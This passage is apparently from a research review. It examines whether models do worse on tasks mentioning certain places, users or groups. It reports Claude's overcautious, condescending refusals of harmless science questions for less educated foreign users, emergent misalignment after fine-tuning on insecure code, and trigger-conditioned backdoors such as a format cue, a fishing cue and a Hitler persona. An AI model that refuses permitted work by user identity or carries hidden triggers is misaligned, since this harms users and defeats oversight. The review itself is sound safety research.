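If irrelevant words of any kind lowered accuracy this much, training data would not be needed to explain the effect of topic words. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a rerun with newer models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5), suggests that the added words were often not irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their altered questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new distracting clause for each of 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. The large drop in accuracy reappeared with these clauses.

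The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to check whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and it classified only 117 as irrelevant. One of the rejected clauses stated that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which plausibly changes the score. On the 117 remaining problems, accuracy fell by no more than two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the check instead, it classified 36% of the clauses as irrelevant, and the drop disappeared on those problems too.

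With 117 questions, each wrong answer moves the score by almost one percentage point, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Using a language model to select irrelevant clauses may also favour clauses that language models handle well. Still, the result makes it unlikely that distraction alone causes large losses in current models, at least on simple problems. These models seem to change their answers mainly when there is some reason to treat the extra information as relevant.

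A model may treat a customer's location as an instruction about what to produce, even though the location contains no number that the model could subtract by mistake. This could partly explain the differences in code written for different named customers. For example, Claude's code became more secure when the customer was a federal agency that has to meet security standards.

### Too little text about a topic

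A model may also do worse on a topic simply because it has seen little text about it. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, measured this with numbers. They studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and a public training set, and two smaller models. They counted how often each number appeared in the training text, then asked the models to add and multiply. Their measure was the gap in accuracy between problems with the most and the least frequent numbers:

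Δ = accuracy(most frequent 10%) − accuracy(least frequent 10%)

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right overall, with a gap of 77.6 percentage points between problems containing common numbers and those containing rarer ones. It got 88.2% of additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Its accuracy on multiplication differed by more than 20 points between problems whose first number was 24 and those whose first number was 23. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the training text.

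These gaps overstate the effect of frequency. All the first numbers were below 100, so the most frequent tenth contained only about ten numbers. These were probably small ones such as 2 and 5, which are easy to multiply by. Razeghi and colleagues report a correlation and don't claim to have separated the effect of frequency from that of difficulty. When a task was easy for every number, such as converting decades to years by adding a zero, the gap nearly disappeared. GPT-J is also very weak by current standards.

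Even so, the study shows how a model could do badly on a subject because little of its training text covers it, even if none of that text is careless or hostile. The Somali animal names fit this explanation well. A model trained on few examples of the word "gorgor" has to guess how many legs the animal has, but it can add up the people that Saxardiid saw at the beach without any information about the name "Saxardiid". Scarce text should therefore matter most when the answer depends on the meaning of the unfamiliar word.

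Lower accuracy on prompts that mention certain places could come from scarce training text, distraction or a learned association with poor work. These explanations predict different results, and researchers could test them by giving an existing model the same problem with different place names.

| Cause of the drop | Invented place | Rarely mentioned place, careful texts | Often mentioned place, careless texts |
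|---|---|---|---|
| Too little text | Largest | Some | None |
| Distraction by extra words | Same for all | Same for all | Same for all |
| Association with poor work | None | None | Largest |

Researchers could find suitable places by auditing public training data, as suggested earlier for code. An invented place is a particularly useful control because no text about it exists. If a model did worse on problems set in a real place than on those set in an invented one, a scarcity of text about the real place could not be the reason.

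The cultural study is only weak evidence about which prediction is right. The average drop was larger for Pakistan (2.5 points) than for Moldova (1.9), although there is presumably much more English text about Pakistan. If scarcity alone caused the drops, Moldova's would be larger. But the difference is small and could depend on which local words the researchers chose.

### When the prompt describes the user

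The foreign names in the maths problems belong to characters, but a prompt can also describe the person asking the question, as a system prompt does when it names a customer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

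The people in the biographies differed in education, command of English and country. One was Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a PhD from Harvard, and another was Alexei, who "come from small village in Russia, not much school there". Some comparisons between biographies cannot isolate the effect of a single trait. Alexei and Dr Williams, for example, differ in nationality, education, grammar and hobbies.

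Another experiment compared users from the United States and Iran with high or low education. Within each country, the two biographies had very similar wording and the same hobbies. The table gives the share of science questions answered correctly.

| User described in the prompt | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
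| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

The results differed across the three models. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama's fell by 12 to 23 points whoever the user was, and was lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. These losses look like distraction by a long irrelevant passage. On TruthfulQA, however, Llama scored higher with most of the biographies than with none.

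Claude had the most striking result, scoring 22 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than for other less educated users, though nationality made no real difference among educated users. Adding an irrelevant biography to the prompt can't explain the drop, because the other biographies were just as irrelevant and did little harm. The combination of country and education evidently mattered.

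Country alone had less consistent effects. In another experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted the online biographies of real PhD students from the United States, Iran and China. They found almost no significant differences for GPT-4 or Llama. On TruthfulQA, Claude scored 78.2% with no biography, 75.8% for the Iranian man, 72.3% for the Iranian woman, 82.2% for the Chinese man and 81.0% for the Chinese woman. Claude did better for the Chinese students than with no biography, which is evidence against the idea that it treats a foreign name as a sign of poor work.

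Each country's biography also had its own text, so the prompts were not strictly paired. For example, the Iranian one introduces the student as "an PhD student". The significance tests allow for variation between questions but not between biographies. Długosz and colleagues discuss this error of treating a few texts as if they represented every text of that kind. The effect of being Iranian and less educated may partly be the effect of one biography. Testing 20 biographies per group, with varied hobbies and names, would show whether the effect is general.

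Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model-written biographies are caricatures and that few people introduce themselves this way. They note that a model could more realistically get such information through features such as ChatGPT's memory, which stores personal details across conversations.

### Refusals and imitation

An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right option, so refusals also lowered the scores. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the prompt contained no biography. GPT-4 refused almost no questions. Llama refused about 2% of questions from less educated foreign users, about the same as with no biography, and slightly fewer from the other users.

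Some of Claude's refusals look like the result of safety training that has spread to harmless questions. It declined to answer the less educated Iranian and Russian users on subjects such as nuclear power, weapons and anatomy, though it answered the same questions for others. When the Russian user asked which type of bomb releases a larger share of its energy as heat, Claude said it had to avoid "topics related to weapons" and suggested talking about fishing instead. With no biography in the prompt, it correctly answered nuclear bombs. The developer's training to refuse dangerous requests may have combined with an association between certain countries and danger, possibly learned from web text. If so, the refusals would result partly from the developer's own choices, which is a problem for the fourth step of the hypothesis.

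When asked how to beat inflation, Claude wrote that "in my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". It answered a question about monkeys in a mock dialect. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of the refusals they examined for less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

The reply about the village imitates the user. The prompt was a first-person biography followed by a question, and the system prompt only told the model to pick one of the options. A pretrained model continuing this text might well write what Alexei would write next. As quality matching predicts, Claude apparently did the same in some cases, despite its post-training.

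In a different refusal, Claude told a user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village" and that it didn't want to mislead them. Claude was speaking as an assistant and withheld information from this user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may cause such behaviour, if it discourages a model from answering people it might misinform. They also think biases in the training data and among the raters contribute.

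Imitating the person in the biography and withholding information from them can produce the same drop in accuracy, but they have different causes and remedies. Stating that the biography describes the user and that the assistant should answer as itself ought to reduce imitation. It would do little to stop a model from withholding information about bombs from a user described as a villager. Researchers could ask the same questions with the biography in the third person, under a heading such as "User profile", and measure how much of the accuracy gap remains.

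A neutral biography would also help separate the effect of mentioning a group from the effect of mentioning any personal detail. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), a study of how six models respond to people in distress, included this control. On posts about suicidal thoughts, the models' average harm score was 0.75 when the writer was a teacher and 0.74 when the prompt gave no identity. The study measured the quality of emotional support, so it doesn't show whether accuracy would be equally stable. But it suggests that adding a personal detail doesn't always change a newer model's response.

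Several biographies included nonstandard English, which other research has examined separately. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) examines what models conclude about speakers from their dialect. This is relevant to whether models learn unfavourable associations with a group's way of writing, but it does not measure whether they solve problems less well for those speakers, because the task is to judge the person.

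### When the model plays a member of a group

Users sometimes ask a model to adopt a persona, or answer as a particular kind of person. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) gave 19 personas to four models and tested their reasoning on 24 datasets. Personas from some social groups lowered the models' scores considerably, and the effect varied by model, persona and dataset. Sometimes a model openly declined to answer because of its persona. In other cases, the answers didn't look biased, and the problem was visible only in the scores. Simple instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent the lower scores.

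A lower score is not always a fault when a model is playing a role. To estimate how difficult maths questions are for schoolchildren, researchers in *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) told a model that it was a student of a given grade and skill level, and that it should "completely forget that you are an AI model". A model that answered every question correctly would have been useless for this purpose.

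That prompt specified the student's ability. A persona defined only by membership of a social group does not, so if the model makes more mistakes when it adopts that persona, the lower ability must come from the model. This is good evidence for the second step of the uneven-data hypothesis, because the model has associated the group with poor performance. The association could come from stereotypes in the pretraining text, although testing finished models can't rule out post-training as the source.

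Telling a model to become someone provides weaker evidence for the third step, because the instruction makes that person's supposed abilities relevant to the answer in a way that a customer's location is not. Since quality matching depends on who the model takes the author to be, it should have the strongest effect when the prompt says the author belongs to the group, a weaker effect when the user does, and the weakest when a character in a maths problem does.

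The results roughly follow that order, with clear losses for personas, mixed results for users and small losses for characters. But the studies used different models and tasks, and the maths problems had other faults, so the results can't confirm the order. A direct test would put the same groups in all three positions. For instance, a model could solve a problem about a farmer from a certain country, solve it for a user who is that farmer, or solve it while playing the farmer. The problem would otherwise be identical and require no knowledge of the country.

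Such an experiment would need harder questions than most of these studies used. Current models get nearly all grade-school problems right, which leaves little room for a name to raise or lower their scores. The researchers would also need to count refusals separately from wrong answers, since mentioning a group could affect the rates of each differently.

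## Broad misbehaviour from narrow training, and from what pretraining text says about AI

If a topic word lowers the quality of a model's work because of the developer's own choices about that topic, the uneven-data hypothesis fails at its fourth step. Two groups of experiments help to judge whether this happens. In one, researchers train a finished model on a narrow set of bad examples, and it begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In the other, they change what the pretraining text says about AI and measure the model's behaviour before and after post-training.

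### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

Emergent misalignment takes its name from a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned finished models, giving them a short period of extra training on about 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with programs that contained security flaws. The answers didn't warn of the flaws, which no user had asked for. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba that preceded Qwen3-Coder.

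The rate of misbehaviour depended on the questions. The original study's 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026).

Betley and colleagues also trained control models. Some were trained on secure programs written in reply to the same requests. Others were trained on the insecure programs, but with requests that asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither kind became broadly misaligned. Since the second kind was trained on the same insecure code as the original models, the code alone can't explain the effect. The researchers' explanation is that a well-meaning assistant could write insecure code for a class, whereas giving it without warning to someone who wanted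 ordinary software suggests bad intentions.

Bayes' rule shows why this difference could matter. If training worked like an exact calculation of probabilities, it would favour each character that the model could play in proportion to

P(character) × P(examples | character)

A helpful assistant and a malicious one are about equally likely to provide insecure code for a class that asked for it, so the educational examples are not evidence of either. A malicious assistant is more likely to add flaws that nobody asked for. If it were only 1% more likely than a helpful one to write each such example, 6,000 independent examples would multiply the odds that the assistant is malicious by 1.01^6000, or about 10^26. The effect of real training is much weaker, since the models still answered most questions normally. But thousands of examples can turn a weak signal into a strong association, while a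 place name in a system prompt is only one piece of evidence.

The effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, did so in both training runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, as many as DeepSeek-R1, so the effect is plausible in a model like R1. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 also became misaligned in one run, which suggests that earlier post-training isn't essential.

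The misbehaviour tended to appear late in fine-tuning. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, before its other answers became measurably worse.

### Misbehaviour that depends on a topic or phrase

CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote worse code when prompts contained particular words, whereas the models in the original study misbehaved on many subjects. Dubiński and colleagues found that the misbehaviour can also depend on a cue in the prompt. They asked fine-tuned models questions such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue that resembled the bad training examples.

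| Model and training examples | Cue in the prompt | Harmful answers without the cue | Harmful answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | Format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Format the answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | The user is preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
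| GPT-4.1: secure code | The user is preparing a class | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | Fishing, seafood or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |

The 7.1% rate qualifies the original result for educational code, because it shows that this training did affect GPT-4.1, although the ordinary test questions hadn't revealed it. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, with a rate of 0.3% when the prompt mentioned a class.

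The recipe experiment comes closest to testing whether mentioning a topic makes a model's answers worse. Every fish recipe in the training set contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. The model then gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip. The researchers hadn't trained it on advice about boredom, so the harmful behaviour had spread from fish recipes to an unrelated request that mentioned fishing.

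The uneven-data hypothesis predicts this kind of effect, but the association was far stronger than one would expect between a real place and poor work. The model had also learned it in fine-tuning, just before the test, and its answers were harmful rather than careless. Dubiński and colleagues found that the model's factual accuracy had not fallen, but they tested it only on questions unrelated to fish or the sea. In a simple follow-up, researchers could ask the same model to write a booking website for a fishing club and another for a hiking club, then compare the security flaws.

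A fixed phrase can have the same effect as a topic. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The prompts for those 90 answers asked for an unusual format, and the answers used it. The model normally called itself ChatGPT, but when a prompt asked for the unusual format, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of its responses.

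### The characters behind the misbehaviour

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied why training on flawed code changes a model's answers on other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they compared the internal activity of GPT-4o before and after such training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which finds features much as the crosscoder described earlier does, but in one model instead of two.

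From 2.1 million features, the researchers picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then amplified each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model began to misbehave. The feature with the strongest effect corresponded to what they call a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In public web text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other influential features were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

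Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters during pretraining. When developers later train it on bad answers, making one of these characters more active is an easy way to predict those answers, but it also brings out the character's other habits. Consistent with this, a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the normal one. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that becoming generally bad is a more stable solution for a model than learning only the narrow task, and that it has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text.

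Hostility and inaccuracy were partly separate. Amplifying the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while amplifying one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. Training on hostile text about a group might therefore make a model hostile when a prompt mentions that group, without making its code worse.

The features could still come from a source other than the web text that activates them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined this in four open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They found features with similar effects, then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated them. The top pages were often about villains, domination or coercive control, and many came from fan sites or blogs on political and moral subjects. The models' training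 data is not public, so the pages came from an open collection that probably resembles it.

Vetter and colleagues then trained the models on the pages they had found. The table shows the highest rates for Google's Gemma 3 27B, with 1,000 examples of each kind.

| Training examples | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages, tidied up as answers | 4.6% | 32.1% |
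| New questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from those pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |

When GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions and answers from random pages instead, the rate was 4.0%, compared with 10.4% under the same training settings. The subject matter of the pages therefore contributed to the misbehaviour, but only after a model had turned the pages into questions and answers. Training on ordinary web pages mostly made the models incoherent.

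This is only mild evidence against the idea that hostile web text is enough to make an assistant misbehave, because a thousand pages shown to a finished model are a poor substitute for pretraining. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model learned in pretraining to the assistant's role, rather than create a new one. In that case, both pretraining and fine-tuning would contribute to the misbehaviour.

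### From a disliked topic to insecure code

CrowdStrike cited the original emergent misalignment paper as a possible explanation for R1's insecure code. In that paper's experiment, training on insecure code led to bad attitudes, whereas CrowdStrike suggested that a bad attitude to certain topics led to insecure code. The experiment doesn't establish that this can happen, because a model may learn to be malicious from flawed code without learning to write flawed code from hostile text.

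An experiment in *SoK* more closely follows the sequence CrowdStrike proposes. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on public comments that contained no code, using hostile comments for some models and harmless ones for others. The models then solved short Python problems, and two automatic scanners checked the programs.

Training on harmless comments raised the number of flaws in the models' programs by 16%, and training on hostile comments raised it by 34%, although the programs worked at least as well as before. Much of the increase after training on hostile comments therefore came from training on something other than code, but the hostile language added to it. If both percentages start from the same baseline, the models trained on hostile comments produced about 16% more flaws than those trained on harmless ones. The effect was smaller in the Qwen model, perhaps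 because it had seen more code.

The two scanners are imperfect measures of security. One of them, Pylint, mostly looks for programming errors and poor style, although the researchers turned off some of its unrelated warnings. The exercises were also short, so they offered few opportunities for serious flaws. The bigger limitation, as evidence about topic words, is that the training affected the models' code in general. The researchers did not link the hostility to a group and then request code for that group.

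The recipe experiment linked bad text to a topic, and *SoK* measured code after training on hostile text, but neither did both. A combined experiment would train a model on hostile comments about one invented group and friendly comments about another, then ask it to write the same programs for each group. Worse code for the first group would support the association that CrowdStrike describes.

Naming a group doesn't always affect the security of code written by ordinary models. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the demographic description of the user in requests for code. In programs by OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the security scanner Bandit found between 34 and 71 issues for each description, compared with 48 for a neutral prompt. The study found no systematic pattern for this model or for Google's Gemini 2.5. Nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's issues were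 minor, so the test provides little evidence about severe flaws.

The effect also depends on what DeepSeek's political training contained. Polite refusals would have done little to make R1 adopt a malicious character, but false answers might have had more effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 confident but wrong answers to trivia questions, always with a system prompt that called for wrong answers to trivia and honesty about everything else. With the same system prompt, the model later gave harmful answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions when it had been trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% when it had been trained on another model's. Training a model to give false answers about Falun Gong could conceivably have a similar effect whenever the name appears, but nobody has shown that this happened to R1.

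R1 might also write worse code because it reasons less. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the version in DeepSeek's app can abandon its step-by-step reasoning when part of a request is politically sensitive. In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 often wrote detailed plans even before refusing, so shorter reasoning may not explain those results. CrowdStrike could check by comparing the length of R1's reasoning before secure and insecure programs on each topic.

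### Changing what pretraining text says about AI

All of these experiments began with a model that had already completed pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining text itself causes bad behaviour by training several models from scratch and changing only the text about AI in their training data.

Much writing about AI, including science fiction and safety research, describes systems that deceive people or seek power. Tice and colleagues asked whether a model trained on such text learns to predict bad behaviour from an AI, and then behaves that way when a prompt describes it as one.

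The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. One model was trained on the ordinary mixture. For another, they removed most text about AI, which made up about 9% of the web data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. Two more models were trained on the ordinary mixture plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly 1% of the total. These included news articles, research papers and film plots in which an AI faced a difficult choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

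The researchers tested the models with 4,174 questions. Each described a situation, such as an AI designing its successor, and offered one good and one bad action. They had used 2,671 of the questions to generate the synthetic documents. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions used to write the documents | Textbook questions |
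|---|---|---|
| The ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the increase from 45% to 51% brought the model to about chance. The increase also did not carry over to the textbook questions, so it is weak evidence that bad examples taught the model to misbehave. The good examples had a large effect, even on questions with no matching documents.

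For the uneven-data hypothesis, the most useful comparison is between the ordinary model and the one trained without most text about AI. Removing those web pages, which nobody wrote to influence this test, lowered the share of bad choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. The removed pages included neutral and technical writing as well as stories about dangerous machines, so the filtered model also knew less about AI, and the gap can't be attributed to negative portrayals alone.

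### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt instructing the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The effect of the pretraining text lasted through post-training, which can't explain the gap because it was the same for every model.

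After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI chose fewer bad actions than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that the extra examples may have made bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct. If the same applied to poor code, a model trained on a lot of it could be easier to train out of writing it, and the effect of uneven data on a finished assistant would be hard to predict from the data alone.

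The researchers also measured general ability on seven tests. After post-training, the ordinary model averaged 49%, compared with 48% for the filtered model and 45% to 47% for versions trained on text about well-behaved AI. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66% to 55% for the version given such text throughout training. The better-behaved models therefore didn't perform better. However, the main comparison of abilities leaves out the model trained on text about badly behaved AI, which would be the closest equivalent to a model trained on poor text about a region.

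The study has other limits. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to measure chance variation. The error bars reflect differences between eight versions of the prompt, not between independently trained models. Choosing between two written actions is much simpler than acting over many steps, and the post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that developers use to improve reasoning.

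In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a more capable model, a pretrained one about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the good documents from *Alignment Pretraining* and another on about as many tokens of the bad ones. A third copy received neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on maths, programming and other reasoning tasks, without safety training.

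On the original two-choice questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents mostly scored about the same, and both did as well as or better than the model without extra documents. One of these tests covered harmful advice and deliberately inserted code flaws. On tasks that required tools, the models' average scores did not differ significantly. They also scored about equally on hard science questions and competitive programming problems, so training on documents about badly behaved AI had no clear effect on their skill.

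OpenAI used far fewer documents than Tice and colleagues and added them later, so its experiment was not an exact replication. But it suggests that extensive reasoning training can override what a model learned earlier about AI. R1 also went through extensive reasoning training, so a bad association from its pretraining would have had to persist through that training.

An association with a place might survive post-training more easily than one with AI. A model plays an AI assistant in nearly every post-training example, so it has many chances to learn how that character should behave, but very few of those examples may mention Tibet. If post-training corrects behaviour only in the situations it covers, it could improve the assistant's behaviour in general without removing an association with a rarely mentioned place.

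### When both stages of training contribute

The fourth step is harder to judge when more than one stage of training matters, and several experiments suggest that pretraining affects how far the results of later training spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models on an artificial set of tasks, varied the share of bad responses in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, and then fine-tuned each model to misbehave on one narrow kind of example. On the hardest task, the rate of misbehaviour elsewhere rose from about 7% to 15% as that share increased. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%.

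Changing pretraining-style text can also stop misbehaviour from spreading. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment with models that had become broadly misaligned after learning reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score instead of doing the task. Documents that broke the link between this cheating and general bad behaviour eliminated the misalignment. However, Tice and colleagues found that their stories about well-behaved AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

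R1's results could have a similar joint cause. Hostile web text might have taught the model an unfavourable association with Falun Gong, and political post-training might then have strengthened it enough to affect code. If the code would not have got worse without that later training, the uneven-data hypothesis would fail at its fourth step, even though the web text had contributed. Researchers could miss this combined effect if they tested only the base model. They would also need to post-train copies of the same base model with and without the political material, then compare the copies' code for each topic.

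### What a test with place names would change

*Alignment Pretraining* uses most of the design needed to test the uneven-data hypothesis. The researchers changed the training text about one subject, kept the rest nearly the same, and tested the models before and after identical post-training. But that subject was the character the model itself plays, and a prompt such as "You are an AI assistant" specifies whose behaviour the model should predict. A request for software for a company in Tibet doesn't specify that the model should act as a Tibetan programmer, so the link between the training text and the answer is less direct.

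The added documents also described choices very similar to those in the test. A model that reads thousands of stories about an AI refusing to deceive people has a clear example to follow when a question gives it a chance to deceive someone. Web text about a region, however, rarely contains instructions for the program a user wants, so a topic word could affect that program only if the model generalised from poor work of other kinds.

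The earlier proposal to plant associations with invented places would take much less compute if researchers added the documents late in training. Tice and colleagues also tried training an existing base model on only one billion more tokens, half of them from synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, this model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version trained on such documents throughout pretraining. Researchers could do the same with programs that mention invented places, and train enough copies to measure the variation between runs.
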